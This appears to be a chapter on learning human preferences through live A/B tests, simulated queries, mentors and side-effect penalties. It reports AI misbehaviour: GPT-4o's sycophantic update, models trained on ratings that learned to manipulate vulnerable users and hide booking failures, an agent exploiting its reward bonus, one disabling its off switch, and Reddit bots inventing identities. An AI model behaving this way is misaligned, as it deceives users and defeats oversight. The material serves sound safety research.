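A company randomly splits a sample of its users into two groups. Group A keeps the current model and group B gets the new one. After some days or weeks, the company compares the two groups and usually keeps whichever model scored better. This is an enacted query, because people in group B bring their real problems to the new model and experience the consequences of its answers.

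OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company learns from live ChatGPT users. OpenAI first tries each new model on stored questions, runs safety checks and has its own experts chat with it. If the model looks promising, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers shown side by side, and how much they use the product. Online shops also look at spending.

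None of these measures exactly matches what users want. Ratings come only from people who bother to give them, usually just after reading the answer, so a user may give a thumbs up to legal advice that loses him his case six months later. Return visits cover all users, but a user may come back because the model solved her problem, because it didn't and she is trying again, or because she is lonely and it flatters her.

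Companies also have a statistical reason to prefer measures of common behaviour. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in a proportion, each group needs roughly

n = 16 p(1 − p) / d²

people, where p is the proportion and d is the change. If half of all users come back the next day, a company needs 160,000 people per group to detect a rise to 50.5 per cent. If 2 per cent buy a subscription, detecting the same relative rise, to 2.02 per cent, takes about 7.8 million. And if the current model seriously harms one user in 10,000, it takes about 16 million people per group to detect that the new one does so a tenth more often, assuming the company records the harm at all.

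*Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner’s Curse* (2026) reports eight tests of changes to web pages, such as rounded buttons, with a median of 2.4 million users per test. Even these tests were too small to measure the effect on purchases or revenue per user in a practical length of time. A/B tests are also short. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* calls this a major difference from medical trials, which often have to follow people for much longer.

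A company that tests several versions and keeps the one with the highest score selects for whatever raises the score, whether or not it intends to. Suppose the score is the sum of helpfulness and flattery, which are independent and normally distributed across versions, and flattery has twice the standard deviation of helpfulness. On average, four-fifths of the winner's lead over a typical version then comes from flattery.

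### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so training favored the kinds of answers users rated well. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

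The update did well on the stored questions, and users seemed to like it in the A/B tests. Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh good scores against a few testers' unease. It relied on the scores and released the update.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. About five days passed between the first users getting the update and the last users losing it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that the product had 500 million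 users a week.

Press reports describe a more specific warning. A New York Times investigation, published in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, says that engineers made many versions of the update, and one, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The accounts differ on what the testers said, but in both, staff had doubts and the users' reactions outweighed them.

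In a large medical trial, a data monitoring committee can recommend stopping because of a problem that nobody planned to measure. OpenAI's testers had a similar job but much less influence. In its two accounts, OpenAI mentions no stopping rule set before the release, although it did watch the results closely and reverse the update quickly.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's personality or reliability as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B test results looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an opt-in trial phase for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes. It also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That will be difficult, because waiting months for the evidence would slow every update, and someone who has come to rely on flattery may report being very satisfied.

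Some users became attached to GPT-4o. OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported a revolt among people who found its successor cold. Only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day, though Fortune estimated that this could be about 100,000 people. We cannot tell from usage figures whether they had always wanted a warmer assistant or had come to depend on this one.

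### Training on ratings from people who can be manipulated

OpenAI noticed the flattery within days, partly because the update went to everyone. A model that misbehaved with only a few people would be much harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on ratings can produce such a model.

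The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely, and used other language models to simulate users. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, who rated the conversations. The researchers then trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, and started the next round with the updated model.

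| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking system had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user taking the risk and enjoying it at first | Leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

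The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded it with good ratings, which is unrealistic, particularly in therapy, where many people would value a hard truth. So the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only some users who would reward harmful behaviour. Even when these users were 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everybody else appropriate advice. It identified them from their background descriptions, which in the main version hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The result held when the descriptions left out the hints of gullibility.

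Suppose 98 out of 100 users give a thumbs up only to honest advice, and the other two only to encouragement. A model that is honest with everyone gets 98 thumbs up, and one that encourages everyone gets two. A model that tells the two groups apart and gives each the kind of response it rewards gets all 100. It would beat the honest model in an A/B test, and the company would see a small improvement in satisfaction.

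Standard tests did not reveal the problem. With 2 per cent of users vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy, even when the examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model learned to stop lying but began discouraging users from booking, for example by casting doubt on the weather at their destination.

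The simulated users' ratings depended on the researchers' instructions, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can do if a few people rate this way, but not how many real people do. Williams and colleagues say that a version with real users would be costly and might be unethical. They found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all these models are small and old by the standards of 2026. They also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions. Hired annotators should be harder to target than users, since the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its output.

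Later studies have tested related risks. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model give false information to everyone, so developers who learn from ratings also have to consider who is giving them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) had participants in the United States, Britain and India interact with a model on public policy, finance or health. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and decisions changed, with real stakes attached to some of the decisions. This is more realistic than a simulation, but it doesn't show whether a model trained on live ratings would learn to single out the people it can manipulate.

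### The Facebook and Reddit experiments

Facebook ran a live test of this kind years before ChatGPT existed. Its software already chose which friends' posts people saw in their News Feed, and the company wanted to know whether emotional posts were more engaging. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how the company changed the feeds of 689,003 people during one week in January 2012.

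The software hid some posts containing a positive word from one group of people, and some posts containing a negative word from another. Each time a person loaded the feed, each such post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being hidden, depending on the person's user number. Each group had its own control group, which lost a similar number of posts picked at random. The controls had to be separate because 46.8 per cent of posts contained positive words and only 22.4 per cent contained negative ones, so hiding a tenth of the positive posts removed about twice as much of the feed as hiding a tenth of the negative ones.

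The researchers then counted the emotional words in people's own posts. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. When it hid negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. People wrote about 200 words each that week, so the largest effect was roughly one fewer positive word for every five people.

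That is tiny, and word counts are a crude measure of mood, but a few people may have been affected much more than the average. The largest effects had a Cohen's d of 0.02, which could mean that everybody changed very slightly, or that 2 per cent of people changed by a full standard deviation and the rest did not change. The published averages don't show which happened. The experiment caused an outcry, and the journal's editor, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's methods might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

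Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind, which gave the researchers a clear measure of success. For each post, language models wrote 16 replies, another model ranked them, and an account posted the top-ranked one. Some replies drew on the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which the software had guessed from earlier posts.

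The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, later analysed the 1,532 comments that 33 accounts had posted:

| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreeing with or correcting the user | 93.3% |
| Citing outside sources, such as laws or research | 74.8% |
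| Appealing to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Referring to the user's identity | 46.1% |
| Claiming an identity, such as a profession or nationality | 42.9% |

The AI accounts had none of the personal experience they claimed, so a large share of their comments relied on invented evidence. Jaidka and Ahmed say that human commenters on the forum appeal to authority much less often, but that comparison comes from earlier studies, not from the same discussions. A language model did the labelling. Jaidka and Ahmed did not measure which tactics won deltas, so the table shows how the accounts argued but not what persuaded people.

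### Is an untested change any better?

Developers can reasonably answer critics of live testing that their products would affect users even without the tests. Facebook's software would have been choosing posts during the week of its experiment anyway, and OpenAI updates ChatGPT several times a year. A company that releases an untested change to everyone also doesn't ask for their agreement, exposes more people than a test would, and has no comparison group to show whether the change harmed them.

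Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, found that people often judge an experiment comparing two policies more harshly than either policy, even when they object to neither. Across 16 studies, 5,873 participants read about a decision and rated how appropriate it was from 1 to 5. In one story, a hospital director wants to prevent infections by reminding doctors of the safety rules. Printing the rules on doctors' badges scored 3.93 and putting up posters scored 4.35, but randomly assigning patients to one or the other to see which works better scored only 2.74. Healthcare workers responded similarly.

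In the four experiments where the researchers coded people's reasons, 18 per cent of those who read about a test complained that nobody had been asked or told. Fewer than 1 per cent made that complaint about a policy applied to everyone, although the policy also involved no consent. Meyer and colleagues warn that such reactions could lead companies to make worse decisions. The education company Pearson, for example, drew criticism for testing encouraging messages in its teaching software on some students. In the test, students who saw no messages attempted more problems. If fear of criticism had stopped the test, Pearson might have given everyone the messages.

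In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) argue that the finding is partly a statistical mistake. If 30 per cent of people can't have milk and a different 30 per cent can't have peanuts, 60 per cent will object to a test of a milk dessert against a peanut dessert, even though none of them minds experiments. Meyer's figures fit this explanation fairly well. In a scenario about retirement plans, 19.4 per cent objected to each policy and 36.8 per cent to the test, slightly less than the sum of the two groups. Dietvorst and colleagues also estimated how each person would have rated the policy they liked less. Across seven scenarios, those ratings averaged 3.44, while ratings of the test averaged 3.48. They did not reanalyse the hospital and drug scenarios, but they object to the design of those scenarios. For example, a director who tests badges against posters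 seems to be withholding one of two life-saving measures for no reason.

Meyer's team reported in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) that some people object to an experiment even when they approve of both options being compared. Mazar and colleagues later found this aversion when they copied one of the original studies exactly. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, they did not find it when they varied the set-up. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli answered in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (2023) that the new versions changed too many things at once to tell which change mattered, and that some of the measures did show aversion.

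What people say about experiments may also differ from what they choose. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about two ways to encourage poor households to replace old fridges. Only 39 per cent picked a randomised test as the most moral option, but 61 per cent said they would choose it. In a second group, whose choices could decide what happened to 200 real households, 72 per cent chose the test. However, these people were deciding for others, so the study does not show that the households would have agreed. Some of these people could also later earn money by predicting the results, which gave them a reason to want the information.

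Meyer's argument works best when both versions being tested would be acceptable to give to everyone. It gives little support to the Reddit experiment, because hardly anyone would accept a forum full of bots that invent personal histories. It does support testing an update like GPT-4o's before release, but OpenAI ran that test and misread the result.

The argument also depends on what would happen without a test. In the care home example, testing routine B on ten resident-months was worth 34 − C points compared with keeping routine A, where C is the disruption. If the manager would otherwise have moved everyone to B, at an expected loss of 20 points, the same test would be worth 54 − C. A company can therefore make almost any experiment look good by comparing it with a careless release, when it could also have left the product unchanged.

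## What if a test cannot be undone?

A company that leaves its product unchanged can still change it later, but it may be unable to undo a change it has already made. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, it restored the old model in about a day but could not undo whatever people had done on the flattering version's advice.

How irreversible a test is depends on how much it would cost, and how long it would take, to give people back what they had. The care home can go back to routine A in one evening, but replacing a night carer could take months, a broken hip may never heal fully, and nothing reverses a death. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives an example of partial restoration. After a forest is cleared for farming, a new one can grow there and look much the same, but its ecology will be different.

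### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that planners who expect to learn more have a reason to put off an irreversible decision. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

Suppose an action yields 1 point now. Later it will yield either 6 points or −4, with equal chance, and nobody can reverse it. Acting now is worth

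1 + (6 − 4)/2 = 2

Someone who waits gets nothing now, but learns which outcome is coming and acts only if it is the good one. Waiting is worth

(6 + 0)/2 = 3

An analyst who compared only acting now with never acting would recommend acting, because 2 is better than nothing. Waiting is better still, because it avoids the loss of 4.

Economists call the value of this flexibility the quasi-option value, and they measure it in two ways. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares waiting with and without the information. Someone who waited and learned nothing would still act later, because 6 and −4 average 1. Learning raises the value of waiting from 1 to 3, so the quasi-option value is 2. The OECD instead compares waiting with the best immediate commitment, which is worth 2, so its quasi-option value is 1. Fisher argued that his measure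 was equivalent to the one investment theorists use, but in this example theirs is 1, the same as the OECD's. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains how the two measures differ. Both lead to the same decision when used correctly.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that an irreversible step can still be the right one. In the example, acting now would be best if it yielded more than 2 points immediately. Waiting can also do harm. If the residents sleep badly under routine A, they will never get back the sleep they lose while the home waits. If that loss is worth more than 1 point, the home should act now.

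Whether to act now also depends on how hard the bad outcome is to undo. Suppose someone who acts and gets the bad outcome can escape it at once by giving up k points, where k is at most 4. Acting now is then worth 4 − k/2, which is better than waiting if k is below 2. If the escape is free but slow, and the loss of 4 builds up steadily in the meantime, acting now is better only if the escape takes less than half of the later period.

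### When only acting brings information

The argument for waiting assumes that people will learn the outcome without acting. They might, if another care home is already using routine B, which replaces the night checks with a bed sensor. But if they can learn the outcome only by acting, they learn nothing by waiting. In the example, waiting is then worth 1 and acting now is worth 2.

A small pilot is better than either. Suppose the home tries the change on a tenth of its residents, and this is enough to reveal the truth. It gains 0.1 points now. Later it either extends the change to everyone, for 6 points, or is stuck with a tenth of the loss:

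0.1 + (6 − 0.4)/2 = 2.9

If the home can reverse the pilot without loss, the value rises to 3.1, more than waiting was worth even when the information was free.

Fisher and Hanemann call this "dependent learning" and say its implications depend on how much action is needed to get the information. A tiny pilot is best if it reveals everything. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, assume instead that larger tests are more likely to reveal the truth, just as a deeper well is more likely to settle whether there is oil. If the chance of learning equals the share of residents in the pilot, the best irreversible pilot includes three-quarters of them and is worth about 2.1, only slightly more than changing everything at once.

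Fisher and Hanemann doubt that dependent learning is the usual case. Biologists, for example, can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting it down. Similarly, a preference learner can use hypothetical or simulated queries instead of an irreversible test, provided that people can judge a night routine without living with it.

### Why trial and error loses its guarantee

Theorists often judge a learning algorithm by its regret, meaning the reward it loses compared with a good policy. In a typical guarantee, total regret over T steps grows only about as fast as √T. Over 10,000 steps, the algorithm loses the reward from about 100 steps, or 1 per cent, so its early mistakes hardly matter in the long run.

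Learning by trying actions works only if the algorithm can recover from its mistakes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with an agent that has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent does not know which is which. If it picks the wrong one, what it learns is useless because it cannot go back.

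Many theorists avoid the problem by assuming that someone periodically resets the agent, or that it can always return to where it was. Others compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. By that standard, an agent trapped in the bad state has zero regret, since nothing it could do there would be better.

### Asking a mentor

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the agent ask a mentor, who shows it what she would do in the current situation. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, and calculate the overall chance of avoiding one by multiplying the chances of avoiding it at each step.

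They first prove that a mentor isn't enough to prevent a catastrophe. In the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor about a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause one, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides all possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one doesn't help the agent find the right action in the next. The agent can ask in only a few regions and has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess adds a tiny risk, but together they make a catastrophe nearly certain.

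A guarantee becomes possible under three further assumptions:

- What the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The possible loss is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known family of policies, simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are recoverable.
- The agent can measure how far its situation is from those it has already asked about.

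The agent then decides as follows:

1. It predicts what the mentor would do.
2. It finds the most similar situation in which she showed it that same action.
3. If even that situation is too different, it asks her and copies her answer.
4. Otherwise it follows its own prediction. It also asks at random now and then, to improve its predictions.

As the number of decisions T grows, the agent's total chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of decisions on which it asks falls towards zero. The 2025 paper adds that its average reward approaches hers as well, with no resets and no limit on the number of situations. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, both the total regret and the number of questions grow no faster than

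T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of features that describe a situation. With one feature, and a constant factor of 1, the bound falls to one question per ten decisions once T reaches 10,000. With ten features, T has to reach 10²², which at one decision a second would take about 300 trillion years. Plaut and colleagues concede that the bound is of little help when n is large, and say that giving the agent data at the start could improve it considerably.

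They also acknowledge that measuring distances perfectly amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. If the agent mistakes a new situation for a familiar one, it doesn't ask, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The theorems compare the agent only with its mentor, which is a further problem for a preference learner. If the nurse in charge always chooses routine A, the agent can satisfy the guarantee by always choosing A too, and it will never find out whether the residents would prefer B. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent can do better than its mentor, as long as the mentor never acts unsafely and sometimes takes the best action, but that result covers only a finite number of situations. The nurse may also know whether B is safe to try, but she can't tell the agent how residents will feel after a week of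 it.

### Penalising side effects

A mentor cannot approve every small change, so some researchers build caution into the agent's reward instead. They test their methods in gridworlds, simple simulations where an agent moves between squares of a grid.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a grid environment in which an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. A box blocks the way. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and could later push it back. The reward ignores the box, so an ordinary agent takes the shortest route. The researchers also keep a score, hidden from the agent, that deducts 10 points if the box ends up in a corner.

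Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) show in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that penalising the agent whenever it cannot return the world to its starting state does not solve the problem. Even if the agent pushes the box right and then back, it ends up on the other side of the box and cannot restore the exact starting state. Both routes therefore get the full penalty, and the agent still takes the short one.

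Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach. If R(x, s) is 1 when the agent can get from state x to state s, and 0 when it can't, then

penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

Suppose there are 100 states. Pushing the box into the corner puts 60 of them out of reach, and pushing it right puts 5 out of reach, so the penalties are 0.6 and 0.05. If the developer multiplies them by 10, the safe route saves 5.5 points, enough for the agent to take two extra steps. In the real tests, agents with this penalty chose the safe route. A variant of the measure gives partial credit for states that take many steps to reach, so it treats slow restoration as a partial loss. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that it does not count what restoration would cost.

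The penalty also needs a baseline, a state of the world to compare with, because the world changes even when the agent does nothing. Each obvious choice can give the agent a bad incentive:

| Baseline | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The world at the start | Prevent changes that other people make | Take sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | Undo its own good work | Save a vase from falling off a belt, collect the reward, then put it back |
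| The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Cause harm that appears later | Put a vase on a belt that will drop it a few steps later |

An assistant that compared everything with how things were on the day the care home installed it might try to stop a resident from moving in with her daughter. Comparing with what would happen if the assistant did nothing is not always safe either. If the assistant runs the alarms, doing nothing means nobody answers them, so almost any other behaviour looks harmless by comparison.

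So far the evidence comes from very simple worlds. The exact calculation compares every pair of states, which is impossible in a real building. In one test, a version of the penalty that counted only lost options led the agent to disable its own off switch. The measure also gives every state equal weight, so it may treat moving a chair as being as bad as breaking someone's hip. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from people.

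### Asking which changes are allowed

In 2018 Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh proposed a more direct method. They describe the world as a list of features. The agent has permission to change some of them and asks before changing the others. Since it can't ask about everything, it chooses its questions by minimax regret, which limits how far a plan could fall short of the best one.

Suppose the care home's assistant has three plans that need permission. Changing the night checks would gain 8 points, changing both the checks and the corridor lights would gain 10, and changing a carer's shift would gain 3. The assistant may ask about only one feature. If it asks about the checks and hears yes, it gains 8 points and misses at most 2. If it hears no, it misses at most 3. If it asked about the lights or the shift instead, it could miss up to 10, so it asks about the checks. It never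 asks about the colour of the torches, because no plan would change it.

The method prevents damage that a penalty would only discourage, but, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, somebody has to list the features first. If the list leaves out how safe residents feel at night, the assistant will never ask about it. A yes or no for each feature also can't express a condition, such as permission to drop the checks only while the sensor is working. The answers are also hypothetical, so a resident may agree to lose the checks and later find that she minds.

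### Harm that comes late or adds up

All of these methods are poor at catching delayed harm. Neither a pilot nor a stopping rule can catch harm that appears after the test has ended. If routine B does damage that takes a year to appear, a month-long pilot will not show it, and the home will extend the damage to all its residents. A mentor can warn the agent only about harms that she expects.

A side-effect penalty can include later harm if the agent simulates what will follow from each action, but the penalty may still give the agent no reason to prevent that harm. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shops. Unless it closes the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase. With the latest-action baseline, the agent receives the penalty when it opens the door,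 whether or not it closes the door afterwards. From then on, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so closing the door would not reduce its penalty.

They recommend comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. But this baseline led some agents to put a rescued vase back on the belt. Closing the door and putting the vase back both return the world to what it would have been, so the comparison alone can't distinguish repairing damage from undoing a benefit.

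Small risks can also add up. If a test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of seriously injuring someone, a manager might reasonably approve it. If the home runs one such test a week for ten years, the chance of at least one serious injury is about 41 per cent. Each test may have been worth its risk, but the same residents may have borne most of the combined risk.

Plaut and colleagues do count the total risk, but only relative to the mentor's. A mentor who avoids catastrophe in 99.99 per cent of her decisions has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without one, and an agent that copied her perfectly would do no better. The agent may also fail to notice harm building up. If its description of a situation leaves out how many disturbed nights a resident has already had, her tenth test looks the same as her first. The agent will treat it as familiar and stop asking for help,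 even though the resident may be exhausted.

The home could keep a running total of each resident's risk across every system that runs tests on her. If it capped her risk of serious injury from tests at 0.5 per cent a year, she could take part in only five of the one-in-a-thousand tests, however useful a sixth might be. The cap would depend on accurate risk estimates, and these would miss any harm that had not yet appeared.

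## Can an agent learn from imagined behaviour instead?

A yearly cap on each resident's risk leaves room for only a few tests. The care home's assistant could collect more answers without counting towards that cap if it simulated what would happen and asked people to judge the simulation. Engineers can write a simulator by hand for a simple machine, but not for the behaviour of residents and carers on a corridor at night. Developers can instead train a learned simulator, also called a world model, on recorded behaviour to predict what follows from each action.

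### How ReQueST works

Reddy and colleagues built their 2019 method, ReQueST, around a learned simulator:

1. An agent moves around at random with nobody judging it, and the developer trains a simulator on the recordings.
2. The program uses the simulator to synthesise trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions.
3. A person labels each step of a trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe.
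4. The program fits a reward model to all the labels so far and goes back to step 2. The loop ends when the person is satisfied with what the model treats as good and as unsafe.
5. Only then does the agent act in the real environment. It simulates several courses of action, starts on the one that the reward model scores highest, and keeps replanning as it goes.

Left to itself, the simulator would mostly produce ordinary behaviour, which teaches the reward model little. ReQueST therefore searches for the trajectory τ that maximises

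J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J(τ) estimates how useful the labels would be, p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the simulator, and λ sets how much realism counts. Ideally J would be the value of information, but nobody can calculate that for a large problem. Reddy and colleagues use four substitutes and synthesise one trajectory for each in every round:

| What J measures | What the labels are for |
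|---|---|
| Disagreement among several reward models | Settling unclear cases |
| High predicted reward | Catching bad behaviour that the reward model scores as good |
| Low predicted reward | Supplying examples of danger, which are rare in ordinary recordings |
| Distance from everything labelled so far | Covering unfamiliar situations |

To see what λ does, suppose the search finds two simulated nights in the care home. On the first, every alarm on the corridor rings at once. This night scores 0.9 on J but has a probability of one in a million. On the second, a carer is slow to answer a single alarm. This night scores 0.5 and has a probability of one in 100. The natural logarithms of the probabilities are about −13.8 and −4.6. If λ is 0.01, the first night has the higher total, 0.76 against 0.45. If λ is 0.1, the second night does, with 0.04 against −0.48.

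If λ is very small, the person may have to label something that could never happen or that makes no sense on the screen, and if it is very large, she sees only nights much like those in the records. The best setting varied between tasks. ReQueST did best in a car-racing video game when every trajectory had to be possible under the simulator, but it needed λ to be 0 in a simple navigation task.

In the navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal on a square map without entering a trap. In training it started in a corner far from the trap, but in the test it started near the trap and had to get around it. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state although the agent had never visited one. The comparison methods used feedback only on behaviour the agent had carried out in training, so they never learned about the trap. Agents trained with those methods ended up in the trap 75 per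 cent of the time.

The same task shows how the search for high predicted reward can help. The first recordings contained good states up and to the right of the starting corner, so the reward model wrongly scored the area beyond the goal as good. The search produced trajectories that led there, and the user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error before any agent could act on it.

This is a favourable test, though. The users were programs that knew the true rewards and never made mistakes. The researchers also wrote the navigation simulator by hand instead of learning it, and each query could place the agent anywhere on the map in one step, including inside the trap. They describe the set-up as a sanity check. The racing game is better evidence, because it used a simulator learned from recordings and ReQueST still beat the comparison methods.

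When the navigation agent started from the same corner in training and in the test, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods and sometimes did worse. Asking about real behaviour is more useful if it already covers the situations the agent will face. Imagined behaviour helps when those situations are missing from the real behaviour, as when a care home is considering a routine it has never used.

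### A test with real people

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with human contractors in a more realistic world. The agent had a first-person view of a 3D arena and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a switch. The arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, told to see and do as much as possible without falling. Their 160 hours produced about 15,000 recordings of up to 15 seconds. After the researchers trained the simulator on these, giving feedback took only ten more hours. The feedback was a curve drawn under each simulated clip to show how good every moment was, rather than a set of labels. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the next 200 from a search for very high or very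 low predicted reward.

A standard reinforcement learning agent, which learned by acting and received the true rewards, ended up eating all three apples. But even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, and the resulting agent ate two apples on average. (An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its attempts.)

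All the falls during ReQueST's training happened to contractors, who slipped off the edge while recording data. The researchers admit they didn't try very hard to prevent this. They also repeated the whole process without the recordings that contained falls, and the final agent was about as safe. It could learn to avoid falls even though its simulator had been trained on none, because the contractors drew a low curve whenever the agent in a clip came too close to the edge.

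In another arena, the standard agent's reward depended on the distance between two red blocks, so it pushed them as far apart as it could and ignored the apples. ReQueST's agent got its rewards from people's curves, so it gained nothing by moving the blocks, and it was the only agent that managed the task. It still bumped into the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were close to its path.

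Yet ReQueST's agent also exploited a flaw in its reward. The curves rose as the agent approached an apple, so its best plan would have been to stand beside one for ever. The researchers therefore added a hand-coded bonus for when a nearby apple vanished from view, which normally meant the agent had eaten it. Sometimes the agent walked up to an apple, turned sharply away and collected the bonus without eating anything.

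The simulator was the main weakness. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long simulations could degrade into a jumble of colours. A developer could use an accurate simulator to check an agent's safety before release, but Rahtz and colleagues say theirs was too inaccurate for that. They instead chose the settings of their reward model by seeing how well agents did in the "real" arena. Doing the same in a setting such as a hospital would defeat the purpose of the method.

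They also left out an obvious alternative, an agent that copies people who do the task carefully. Copying may be just as safe, but they argue that a copy is limited by the skill of the people it learns from, whereas an agent that plans for itself could do better.

### What does simulator error cost?

In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) worked out how errors in the simulator affect the number of questions the agent needs to ask. An offline agent learns from existing records, such as those of an intensive care unit, and may not try anything out, but it can still ask an expert to compare two courses of treatment.

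Their method, Sim-OPRL, trains several simulators on the records and several reward models on the answers so far. It then chooses each question as follows:

1. For each reward model, it finds the plan that would be best if that model were right. It penalises plans that lead to situations where the simulators disagree.
2. Among these plans, it picks the two whose outcomes the reward models disagree about most.
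3. It simulates both plans and asks which result is better.

Like Regan and Boutilier's program, Sim-OPRL concentrates on questions whose answers could change the plan. ReQueST searches for disagreement whether or not resolving it could change the plan.

Pace and colleagues prove a limit on how far the final plan can fall short of the best possible one. Leaving out factors that change slowly, it is

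shortfall ≤ aC/√M + b/√N

where M is the number of recorded steps, N is the number of answers, and a and b depend on the problem. C measures how poorly the records cover what the best plan would do. The first term is the cost of an inaccurate simulator, and asking more questions does not reduce it.

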